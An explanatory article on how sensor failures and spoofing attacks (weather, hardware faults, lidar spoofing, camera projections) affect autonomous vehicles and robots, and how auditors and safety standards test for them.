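# How sensor failures reach the decisions of robots and autonomous vehicles, and how auditors test for them

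## From sensor reading to action: the parts of the system and who checks them

Robots and autonomous vehicles choose their movements from what their sensors report. A warehouse robot, a drone and a driverless taxi all repeat the same cycle. They measure their surroundings and their own motion, turn the measurements into a description of the situation, pick a path, move, and measure again. Some measurement errors disappear during this cycle and do no harm, but others lead to crashes, such as a car driving into the back of a truck. Auditors, meaning anyone outside the development team who judges whether such a machine is safe enough, have to work out which errors are dangerous, often with only partial access to the machine.

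### What the sensors measure

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes sensors that measure the machine itself, such as encoders that count wheel rotations, from sensors that measure its environment. It also distinguishes passive sensors, which measure the energy that reaches them, from active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back.

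A camera is a passive sensor. Each pixel collects light during the exposure, which gives colour and fine detail but no distance. A point at sideways offset X and distance Z appears in the image at x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length, so a truck twice as big and twice as far away covers the same pixels. Software must infer distance from a second camera, from motion, or from what it has learned about the usual size of trucks. Cameras also do badly at night and when facing the sun, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of ways to combine sensors.

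Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. The echo from a truck 60 metres ahead takes 400 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Lidar works in the dark because it emits its own light, but the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) notes that bad weather affects it heavily. It does not measure colour, so it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one.

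Radar does the same with radio waves, and it gets relative speed directly from the frequency shift of the echo. Its picture is coarse and depends on what objects are made of. Metal returns a strong signal, while wood is virtually transparent to radar, according to *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates radar "very good" in rain, fog, snow and dust, and rates both camera and lidar "poor". So in fog, a car with all three sensors has something closer to one good chance of finding a truck and two weak ones, rather than three independent chances.

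A satellite positioning receiver calculates its own position but measures nothing about its surroundings. It compares synchronised signals from at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. In a tunnel, or anywhere else without a clear view of enough satellites, it cannot calculate its position.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure acceleration, gyroscopes measure rotation rate, and software adds up the readings to get orientation, speed and position. The errors add up too. If the estimated orientation is off by a tenth of a degree, the software subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction, which leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about 0.017 m/s². This produces a position error of 0.9 metres after ten seconds and 31 metres after a minute. Gammelli and colleagues call this drift,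 and the remedy is regular correction from satellites, cameras or some other reference.

Robot arms and hands also have touch and force sensors, which measure pressure or load where the machine meets an object. They give no reading until contact, so everything before the grasp depends on vision. Many indoor robots use depth cameras for this. Gammelli and colleagues note that most consumer models work only between about 0.5 and 5 metres and cannot measure transparent or highly reflective surfaces. A drinking glass on a table can therefore be missing from the depth image.

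### One frame through a modular system

Most published work on sensor errors assumes a modular design, in which separate pieces of software pass results to one another. *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes the same basic chain of modules in cars, ground robots and drones. The following example traces a single frame of data through the system of a car on a motorway with a slow truck ahead.

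Perception, the part that turns readings into a description of the surroundings, finds the truck in the camera image and in the lidar points. Sensor fusion combines the two detections into one entry on a list: truck, same lane, 60 metres. Much of the information has already been lost by this point. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that detectors typically pass on only a box and a class label, without the context of the scene. Localisation works out where the car is, usually by matching satellite or camera data against a detailed map.

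Tracking then links the truck in this frame to the truck in earlier frames. If the distance was 61 metres a tenth of a second ago and is 60 now, the car is closing at 10 metres per second and has about six seconds. If the latest distance is wrong by half a metre, the closing speed comes out as 5 or 15 metres per second, and the time left as about twelve or four seconds. Trackers smooth over several frames to reduce this error, but this makes them react later when the truck does brake. Prediction extends the truck's motion into the next few seconds. The planner uses these results to choose a manoeuvre, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and control turns the manoeuvre into steering and brake commands.

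Autonomous cars use maps and combine data from several sensors to determine which lane they are in, and predicting what other road users will do is a major part of their task. Ground robots and drones mostly work in less orderly places, where Zhang and colleagues emphasize tracking the machine's position in real time and avoiding nearby objects. Ground robots can measure their movement by counting wheel turns, but drones can't, and they need inertial sensors just to stay level. A quadrotor that loses its inertial sensor will therefore fall within moments, while a car will stay upright.

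The parts of one machine also run at very different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a quadrotor. The last column is calculated from these rates for a drone flying at 10 metres per second.

| Part of the drone | Updates per second | Distance flown between updates |
|---|---|---|
| 3D map | 2 | 5 m |
| Trajectory planner | 10 | 1 m |
| Object detection | 30 | 33 cm |
| Flight controller | 200 | 5 cm |
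| Inertial sensor | up to 1,000 | 1 cm |

Some flight controllers run even faster. Zhang and colleagues report that the innermost loop of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, updates 400 times per second. A bad gyroscope reading can therefore reach the motors within a few milliseconds, long before the planner runs again. A false obstacle in the map takes longer to have an effect and stays there for at least half a second. An auditor who tests only a drone's camera software leaves out the gyroscope path, which is the fastest way for a sensor failure to cause a crash.

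### Designs without an object list

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned network that maps sensor input to a path or a control command. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, built in 1989, which fed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a small laser range image through 29 hidden units to produce a steering curvature. Gammelli and colleagues argue that the chain's functions remain in such designs in some form. That seems right, because the network must still represent the fact that a truck is ahead, but it never has to output that fact in a form anyone can check.

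In robotics the equivalent is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works in and around this field and describes three architectures. The first is a single network that goes from image to action. The second connects a slow vision-language model to a fast action module through internal features that have no fixed meaning for a human reader. Only the third, the hierarchical type, passes along something a person can read, such as a written subtask or a path drawn on the image. This helps auditors, but a subtask like "pick up the cup" gives them much less to inspect than a list of objects with positions and speeds.

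Most of these models also use only the current time step, so if a smear on the lens hides the cup in this frame, the model can't use earlier frames to keep track of it. The large models are also slow. OpenVLA, with seven billion parameters, manages about 6 updates per second on a desktop graphics card, whereas reactive control needs 20 to 50, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026). To compensate, developers have the model output a batch of future actions at once. GR00T N1, Nvidia's humanoid model, produces 16 actions at a time and plays them at 120 per second, so one bad image can steer the robot for 0.13 seconds before a new one corrects it. With slower models and longer batches, the error can last longer.

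Without an object list, an auditor loses a way to test the car as well as a way to see what it detected. In a modular car, the auditor can delete a truck from the list and watch how the planner responds. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test at scale, at the point where perception passes its output to control. A pure end-to-end model may have no such point. Zhang and colleagues' survey of how errors propagate between modules excludes end-to-end driving. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the available evidence for end-to-end systems comes mostly from benchmark scores, with few formal safety guarantees.

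Part of the industry is moving toward single end-to-end systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, warned about competitors' growing reliance on them in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its whole system end to end, but the system still outputs objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer independent.

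The check may not be fully independent of the driving model, because the objects that support it come from the same encoder that feeds that model. If the encoder misses a truck, the check may miss it too, unless it has other inputs that Waymo does not describe. Learned features also pass between the components alongside the objects, so a correct object list does not prove that the path was based on it. Only an assessor with access to the system could settle these two points.

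### Fault, error, failure, and the conditions that count

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside. In the truck example, the fault is overheating damage to a strip of the camera's image sensor. The next frame has a dark band that covers the truck, so the truck is missing from the object list. This missed detection is the error. The planner keeps the car at the same speed and the car hits the truck, which is the failure. The chain can stop before a failure if the truck is in an unaffected part of the image or if radar still adds it to the list.

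Whether a problem is called an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. If the object list omits a truck, the team that builds perception would call that a failure of their product, while someone judging the whole car would call it an internal error that may or may not cause the car to fail.

Nascimento and colleagues also sort faults by how long they last. A processor damaged by heat stays damaged until someone replaces it, while a bit flipped by electromagnetic interference is a one-time error. Intermittent faults, such as a lidar connector losing contact only at certain temperatures, are harder for an auditor to catch because they may well not appear on the day of the test.

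The chain can also start without a broken part. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs in reduced visibility. NHTSA (2026) reviewed Tesla's responses and found further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The cause here is poor visibility, and the cameras may be intact, but the error and the failure look the same as in the example with the damaged sensor.

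Whether poor performance in low visibility should count against a system depends on its operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer means it to work. If a campus shuttle runs only in daylight at 25 km/h, its poor night vision matters little. But fog can arrive in the middle of a trip, so the machine or its driver has to notice when it has left the domain. NHTSA's investigation is largely about this problem, which the agency describes as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A developer could also cheat by declaring, after a crash, that the conditions that caused it were outside the domain. An auditor therefore needs the domain in writing before the tests start, and needs to compare it with where people use the machine.

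### Who audits, and what they get to see

Independent assessors work at the developer's invitation. In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and the programme behind its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are acceptably safe. According to Waymo (2025), the assessors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff and checked that Waymo applied its policies in practice, and they spent several days on site for the remote assistance audit. This gave them deep access to how Waymo builds and manages its safety argument, but Waymo's account mentions no tests of what the sensors detect.

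An approval authority decides whether a system may go on the market, and it can ask for the developer's evidence before approving it. The public may see none of that evidence. The Netherlands approved the supervised version of Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and the Dutch authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

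Defect investigators step in after something has gone wrong in use, and unlike other kinds of auditor, they can compel answers. NHTSA opened its visibility probe in October 2024 and sent Tesla the 24-part *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) in July 2026. The request demands an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Tesla had removed radar from its cars. The penalty for not answering could reach $27,874 a day, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The process is slow. NHTSA sent the request more than twenty months after the probe began, and its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) then gave Tesla extra time for part of the reply.

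Outside researchers and journalists can work only with public information or systems they build themselves. The news site Electrek matched two fatal crashes, each involving a Tesla that had stopped in a live motorway lane, to reports in the US regulator's files. Popa writes that Tesla had redacted the crash narrative, the software version and the field for the operating area. Without those fields, outsiders cannot tell whether the car was inside its operating domain or whether a later update has changed its behaviour. Academics often work without the commercial product. Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations in an open-source traffic simulator, where they controlled every input and could publish everything. It is unclear how far the results of such work apply to commercial cars.

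The auditor first lists the ways inputs can degrade, break or be forged, then traces which of these errors reach a decision. The auditor sets pass criteria before testing the system on recorded data, in simulation and on real machines. The auditor then checks whether the machine detects its own degradation, puts an upper bound on how often sensing failures cause harm, and finally judges the evidence as a whole.

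## Listing how inputs degrade: weather, light, dirt, wear and hardware faults

An auditor who asks engineers what can go wrong with a camera will hear about fog, glare and dirt, but probably not about a failed colour filter. To avoid such gaps, reliability engineers use a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). They split a device into components, list the ways each one can fail, and record the cause of each failure and its effect on the output. Then they rank the failures by probability and severity and deal with the worst.

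*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists 26 ways a car's front camera can fail, from dead pixels to salt-water corrosion. The list covers the lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. Ceccarelli and Secci did not rank the failures because they had no credible data on how likely each one is. An auditor can use their list to check a developer's list for gaps, but the developer has to supply the frequencies, for example from fleet maintenance records.

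*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also covers lidar and radar. It groups failures by root cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software inside the sensor, and combinations of these. Combinations are easy to miss because an FMEA covers one component at a time. For example, a cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses inside and scatters light in ways that neither the crack nor the moisture would alone. The catalogue leaves out satellite receivers, inertial sensors and ultrasonic sensors, so the auditor has to add them. For a robot, the auditor also has to add wheel encoders, depth cameras and touch sensors.

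### Cameras

In darkness a camera collects too little light, and image noise hides low-contrast objects such as a pedestrian in dark clothes. Glare drives the affected pixels to their maximum value, which erases the detail in that part of the image. Fog, dust and falling snow lower the contrast of distant objects most, while mud or ice on the lens covers the same part of every image and hides objects there at any distance.

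To find out which failures matter, Ceccarelli and Secci simulated them in street photographs and ran six object detectors on the altered images. They scored the detectors by average precision, which falls with both missed and false detections. The table gives the worst result among the four detectors that used a single camera.

| Failure added to the image | Clean score | Score with failure |
|---|---|---|
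| 500 dead pixels | 88% | 84% |
| Dirt on the lens, worst of 36 patterns | 86% | 74% |
| Scratched lens, worst of 16 patterns | 88% | 60% |
| Sun flare | 89% | 57% |
| Raindrops on the lens, worst of 5 patterns | 88% | 21% |
| Uncorrected colour fringes with blur | 87% | 1% |

People can't reliably predict these scores from how bad an image looks. At one moderate blur level, no detector scored above 60%, even though a person could still make out the cars. The detectors are now old, so their scores provide little evidence about current models. The list of failures is still more useful, and Possenti and colleagues take many of their camera entries from it.

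Ceccarelli and Secci also fed images altered to mimic camera failures to a simulated driver that used only a camera. It had four collisions in 150 runs with clean images and five with a single black pixel. With all-black images it still finished some straight-road runs because the car drove ahead and nothing was in the way, so a run without a crash is weak evidence that the camera worked.

Rain in the air and water on a sensor's window need separate entries, and a list based on weather reports would miss the second. From January 2022 to March 2024, the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office pointed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets up to 250 metres away. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes a day with two spells of rain. During the heavy spell, the camera image became less sharp as the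 rain rate rose. During the later, lighter spell, when less than 7 millimetres fell per hour, drops on the camera's window at times made the image worse than the heavy rain had. All three types of sensor also took time to recover after the heavy rain stopped.

### Lidar, and how far it reaches in fog

As a lidar wears out, its laser loses power, which shortens its range. A worn scanning mechanism narrows its field of view. Even a lidar in good condition can get no echo, or a strange one, from glass, water and very dark materials, according to the review *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*. Possenti and colleagues add that wet asphalt can make the road surface disappear from the data.

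Rain in the air affects long-range lidar more than short-range lidar. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, another review, reports that rain of 2 millimetres per hour can cut a lidar's range from 2 kilometres to 1.2. Few cars need that much range, and the same rate of loss would reduce a range of 200 metres only to about 185.

Fog is a different matter, and a short calculation gives a fair idea of how different. The echo from a target that fills the laser beam weakens with the square of its distance R. Fog weakens it further. On a one-way trip, a fraction exp(-aR) of the light survives, where a is the extinction coefficient, as *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) sets out. The pulse has to travel there and back, so the received signal is proportional to

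exp(-2aR) / R².

The visibility V is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 2% of its original value, so exp(-aV) = 0.02 and a = 3.9/V. At a visibility of 200 metres, a is about 0.0196 per metre.

Now take a target that the lidar can just detect at 200 metres in clear air. Its echo there has a strength of 1/200², which is the weakest signal the lidar can use. In fog the lidar can just detect the same target at the distance where exp(-2aR)/R² equals 1/200². Taking the square root of both sides and rearranging gives

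R × exp(aR) = 200.

At 61 metres, aR is 1.19 and exp(1.19) is 3.3, and 61 times 3.3 is about 200. The fog has cut the lidar's range from 200 metres to about 61, although a person in the same fog could make out a large dark object at almost 200. The truck in the earlier example, 60 metres ahead, would be at the limit of the lidar's range.

The result depends on the definition of visibility. Some papers define it by a contrast of 5%, which gives a = 3.0/V. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of foggy driving, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) both use this definition. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) uses 3.912 but mistakenly calls it the 5% value, since the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is 3.0. The table shows the range for the same target under both definitions.

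| Stated visibility | Lidar range, 2% definition | Lidar range, 5% definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 123 m | 134 m |
| 500 m | 95 m | 106 m |
| 200 m | 61 m | 70 m |
| 100 m | 41 m | 48 m |
| 50 m | 26 m | 31 m |

If a developer's operating domain includes "fog with visibility down to 200 metres", the auditor should ask which definition of visibility applies, because the choice changes the range by nine metres.

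The formula leaves out several effects, most of which degrade the sensor's data further. The biggest is light that the fog scatters back to the sensor. The simulation in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* compares the echo from the target with the echo from the fog and keeps the stronger. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves closer to the sensor and becomes a phantom. The planner may then receive a false obstacle just ahead of the car in place of the truck.

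The formula also assumes uniform fog. Real fog is patchy, so it weakens some laser beams more than others and can hide half a vehicle from the lidar. To reproduce this, *Fog-FWL* (2026) used a fog machine to put local clouds between a lidar and parked vehicles. It rated a recording "hard" if the vehicles' echoes fell below 40% of their clear-air strength. In uniform fog with 200 metres of visibility, everything beyond about 23 metres would be rated hard. The formula also ignores water on the sensor's window and noise from sunlight, and detection software usually needs several points on an object, not just one.

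In both rain and fog at the UK site, the echoes from a lidar target became weaker, but the number of points on the target went up. Smith and colleagues suspect that water on the target's surface scattered more light. A developer who judges a lidar's health by counting points may therefore see the count rise while the sensor gets worse.

### Radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors

Radar is known for working well in fog, but droplets on surfaces may weaken its signal. *FogDrive* includes radar data with no fog effect, which is reasonable for fog in the air. At the UK site, however, the radar signal fell steadily through a foggy morning while visibility stayed about the same. Smith and colleagues attributed this to droplets building up on the targets and the sensor. The signal from one target, 175 metres away, stayed low after the fog had gone. Rain weakened the radar echo by about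 0.16 decibels for each extra millimetre per hour. At 50 millimetres per hour, that would leave about a sixth of the signal, though the measurements vary most at the highest rain rates.

Radar also reports ghost objects. A signal can bounce off a guard rail on its way to or from a car, and because this path is longer, the radar reports a second car further away, often on the far side of the rail. Pulses from other vehicles' radars and lidars can also interfere if a sensor mistakes them for its own. Few hardware faults are listed for radar, perhaps only because few people have looked for them. The main source that Possenti and colleagues cite for worn-out amplifiers and antenna elements concerns radar on aircraft.

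Satellite positioning can go wrong among tall buildings even when enough satellites seem to be available. If a signal reaches the receiver only after bouncing off a building, and the bounce adds 30 metres to its path, the receiver measures the distance to that satellite as 30 metres too long. It still calculates a position, but the wrong one. Trees also weaken the signal.

Inertial sensors develop offsets as the temperature changes and as they age, and these offsets add to the drift described earlier. When a robot's wheels slip, its wheel encoders count distance it has not travelled. A film of water on an ultrasonic sensor, the kind used for parking, dampens its sound waves.

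### Mounting, clocks and lost data

A sensor can work perfectly and still give the system wrong positions if its alignment or clock is off. If a minor bump turns a lidar by half a degree, an object 100 metres away appears 0.87 metres to the side of its true position, which is enough to put a truck partly in the wrong lane. Vibration and heat can cause the same error gradually. Similarly, if a camera's time stamps are 50 milliseconds off and the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, the system places a parked van 1.5 metres from its true position. When camera and lidar disagree by that much, sensor fusion may treat one van as two.

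Data can also be lost before they reach the rest of the system. An ageing timing circuit drops frames, a loose plug cuts the connection, and the sensor's own software can crash, deliver frames in the wrong order, or filter out valid detections as noise. Filtering errors are particularly hard to audit, because a recording made after the filter doesn't include the detections it removed.

### Sorting the list by what the planner receives

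The list now has dozens of entries, too many to test each one in every driving situation. But many of them affect the planner in the same way. A truck hidden by mud and a truck hidden by glare are both missing from its input. An auditor can therefore sort the entries by effect: an object is missing, phantom, misplaced, misclassified or late. Nascimento and colleagues use a similar list of six effects in their simulations. They divide missing objects into single missed detections and blind regions, and misplaced objects into errors of angle and errors of distance, but they have no category for misclassification.

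| Failure | What the planner receives | How long it lasts | Is it easy to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (lidar) | Distant objects missing, phantoms nearby | Transient | No, frames keep arriving |
| Low sun (camera) | Objects missing, traffic lights misread | Transient | Partly, from saturated pixels |
| Mud on the window | Objects missing in one area | Until someone cleans it | Partly, the patch never moves |
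| Failed colour filter | Objects missing or misclassified | Permanent | Yes, if software checks colours |
| Reflection off a guard rail (radar) | Phantom car | Transient | No |
| Sensor knocked out of line | Everything misplaced | Permanent | Only by comparison with another sensor |
| Wrong time stamps | Moving objects late or misplaced | Permanent or intermittent | Only by comparison with another clock |
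| Loose plug | Everything from that sensor missing | Intermittent | Yes, frames stop |
| Satellite signal bouncing off buildings | Own position wrong | Transient | Rarely |
| Tunnel | No satellite position | Transient | Yes |

One physical failure can have several effects. Ceccarelli and Secci added colour fringes to the image from one camera of a two-camera detector. The detector still found many of the cars but put them in the wrong place. Its score for finding cars in the flat image fell from 90% to 58%, while its score for placing them in three dimensions fell from 71% to 1%.

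How long a failure lasts affects how to look for it. A workshop inspection will find a permanent fault, but finding an intermittent one requires long recordings across a range of temperatures and road surfaces. Tracking can often bridge a transient fault if it is short enough. When a camera running at 30 frames per second drops one frame, it loses 33 milliseconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about a metre. Five seconds of glare, in which the same car travels about 150 metres, are much harder to bridge.

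The last column of the table may well be the most important. If the machine detects that a sensor has failed, it can slow down, rely on other sensors or stop. Otherwise it carries on as before. Smith and colleagues give the example of heavy rain that cuts a camera's range from 100 metres to 20. Unless the vehicle detects the loss, it will wrongly infer that there are no obstacles beyond 20 metres. A camera that stops working is in this sense safer than one that loses most of its range, at least if the software checks that frames are arriving. NHTSA's investigation of Teslas in low visibility concerns an undetected loss of this kind.

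Possenti and colleagues point out that sensor fusion methods hide the degradation of one sensor without identifying the faulty sensor. The car drives normally on its remaining sensors but has lost its backup, and nobody finds out until another sensor fails.

### Two standards for two kinds of hazard

The car industry divides this list between two standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a dead image sensor or a software crash. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011), since replaced by a newer edition, sets out the standard's early phase, which goes from defining the system to analyzing its hazards to developing a safety concept. Analysts rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver or others could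 prevent it. The rating determines how strict the requirements are. Engineers then work out which component faults could cause the hazard, and show that these faults are rare enough or that the system catches them in time.

Fog doesn't fit this method, because nothing has broken. The lidar meets its specification and still misses the truck. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases under the term "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or technology that does not perform well enough. It excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, so deliberate attacks need a separate analysis.

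The core of ISO 21448 is the search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into a hazard. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a sequence that starts from the operational design domain, goes on to the conditions that could impair the system, and ends with concrete test scenarios. For the lidar in fog, it could go like this:

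1. The domain includes motorways in fog.
2. The planner needs to know about a stopped truck at 100 metres. (This figure is only an assumption here.)
3. The lidar's known weakness is that fog shortens its range. Setting R to 100 in the fog formula and solving for the visibility gives about 560 metres.
4. The triggering condition is therefore fog with a visibility below about 560 metres, with a stopped truck ahead.
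5. The team checks whether the car's response is acceptable, for instance because radar finds the truck or because the car has already slowed down.
6. If it isn't, ISO (2022) lists options that include modifying the system, restricting where or when it operates, and handing control to someone else.

The problem starts in fog that many drivers would call light. Without the calculation in step 3, a team might have written "dense fog" and tested at 100 metres of visibility.

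Step 5 is easy to get wrong. The standard distinguishes an insufficiency that can cause a hazard alone from one that does so only in combination with others. For combinations, it allows a developer to lower the validation targets if the insufficiencies are independent, according to a passage quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025). Camera and lidar are independent when a wire breaks, but fog can affect both at once. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to justify independence for each triggering condition.

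The method can only handle conditions that someone has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and much of the work is shrinking the group that is both hazardous and unknown. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes one way to do this for a navigation system. An AI generates layouts with clutter, hidden areas and narrow passages, a simulator runs them, and any layout in which the system violates a safety limit goes on the list. This finds new combinations of known features, but it seems unlikely to find something like drops on a camera window unless someone has built drops into the simulator.

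Both standards apply to road vehicles, though their reasoning also applies to robots and drones. Both are being revised. Work on a new ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* was at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

Some failures involve both standards. If the heater in a camera housing breaks and ice forms on the window, the broken heater falls under ISO 26262 and the ice under ISO 21448. The hardware team may rate the heater as unimportant because the camera works without it, while the team that studies weather assumes the heater works. An auditor should look for this case in both analyses, because each team has reason to think the other has covered it.

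## Listing how inputs are forged: spoofing and adversarial objects

Sensor failures caused by fog happen by chance, but an attacker can time a false reading to do the most harm. The frequency of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to future ones. A method that nobody has used on a public road could become common within weeks if someone starts selling a device for it, so auditors rank these threats mainly by how hard they are to carry out.

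Forged inputs mostly affect the planner in the ways already listed: an object is missing, phantom, misplaced, misclassified or late. For each sensor, an auditor can ask whether someone outside the machine could cause each effect. Spoofing feeds the sensor a false physical signal, such as a flash of light that a lidar registers as an echo. An adversarial object has a shape or markings that make the software misread it, even though the sensor is working correctly.

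### Lidar: phantom objects and vanished ones

A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from someone else's laser pulse. If a false pulse arrives while its receiver is active, the lidar calculates a false distance. Enough false points in the shape of a car make a phantom car appear in the lidar data, and a pedestrian disappears from the data if false pulses move all of the pedestrian's points elsewhere.

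Until 2023 nearly all the evidence on lidar spoofing came from a single lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars, three from an older generation and six from a newer one. They applied the measured effects to five object detectors of three types: some group the points into small blocks, some work on the points directly, and some do both. They also trained one detector on five different datasets. Their 15 findings, presented at a security conference in 2024, helped attackers in some respects and defenders in others.

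Earlier phantom-object attacks had used about 200 false points. Sato and colleagues placed more than 6,000 on the VLP-16, over more than 80 degrees, from up to ten metres away and in daylight. They could also draw a shape of their choice, which earlier papers had assumed but never shown. The points were off by about 10 centimetres within a frame, and the whole shape jittered by about 35 centimetres between frames. Earlier simulations had assumed larger errors and so underestimated the attack. A nearby car normally produces about 2,000 points, so an attacker could draw a complete car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. Software defences that detect phantoms by their low point count fail against this attack.

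However, of the seven lidars they compared for this attack, only the VLP-16 let them draw a chosen shape. The other older model fires two lasers at once, so false points came in pairs at the same distance. The newer models have one of two protections. Timing randomisation varies the moment the lidar fires, so the attacker can't predict it and the false points land at random distances. With pulse fingerprinting, the lidar fires pairs of pulses with a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the matching gap. Both features exist to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, so any security they provide is a side effect.

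Against the five detectors trained on the same data, timing randomisation cut the success rate of phantom attacks from between 80% and 100% to an average of 16% to 34%. Fingerprinting lowered the success rate by only 3%, because it let through about 100 false points, which was enough to fool most detectors. A stricter version that let through only ten would have helped more.

The training data affected the results as much as the lidar did. Detectors trained on two of the five datasets reported a car from as few as ten points, and randomisation did little to protect them from phantoms. The same detectors were also the hardest to stop from detecting a real car. Tuning a detector against one attack may therefore make the other easier, so an auditor should ask for results on both.

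The best earlier method for making objects vanish also depended on predicting the lidar's timing, so it failed against every newer model. It needed the lidar to discard very close points, too, which one of the newer lidars keeps. Sato and colleagues instead flooded the lidar with pulses, which scatters the real points to random distances and needs no prediction. This worked on both generations and hid five real cars for more than ten seconds from a detector used in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They also found that sending a lidar's own light back to it may hide objects from flash lidars, which light the whole scene at once.

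At the detector level, both protections seemed to help against the flood. Randomisation cut its success by 35% on average and fingerprinting by 63%. Sato and colleagues then simulated a car running Apollo and driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan. They started the attack at different distances and ran ten trials for each.

| Lidar | Protection | Crashes, attack from 10 m | From 15 m | From 18 m |
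|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| VLP-32c | None | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Helios | Timing randomisation | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomisation prevented no crashes once the attack began 18 metres out, despite its good score at the detector. Fingerprinting prevented all of them, although it had barely hindered phantoms. The flood removed fewer points than the older, more precise method but caused about as many crashes on the VLP-16. An auditor who saw only the detector scores would have missed these results.

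One newer lidar lost only 28 points, possibly because the team could not buy a strong enough laser at the uncommon wavelength it uses. If that wavelength becomes popular, this protection may disappear.

The study did not attack a moving vehicle, and it could not include lidars that are not for sale, such as Waymo's. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested spoofing against a moving car on a road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Previous attacks on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. Their roadside device tracked a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. A pedestrian beside the lane stayed undetected at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding the driver's reaction time. The lidar had timing randomisation but no fingerprinting.

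A human drove that car. In a separate test, a small vehicle running the open-source driving system Autoware normally stopped seven metres before an inflatable car, but drove into it when under attack. The vehicle also stopped for a phantom wall and stayed there. It had an older, unprotected lidar and did not exceed 5 km/h in the crash test. A self-driving car seems likely to crash at higher speed too, but none did in these experiments.

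Attackers can also manipulate a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference instead of lasers, as Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed in *PhantomLiDAR*. Lidar attacks can also falsify the machine's estimate of its own position on its map, by more than 4.2 metres in *SLAMSpoof* (2025).

### Cameras: blinding, projections and patterns

A bright light aimed at a camera blinds it much as low sun does, and software can detect both in the same way. But an attacker can choose which part of the scene to hide, and can attack at night, when the driver or developer expects no glare.

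An attacker can instead use a projector to add false objects. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a person onto the road, and a Tesla slowed down for it. The camera recorded the picture correctly, but the software classified the flat image as a real person. Projections fade in daylight, and a lidar or radar would detect no object at that spot.

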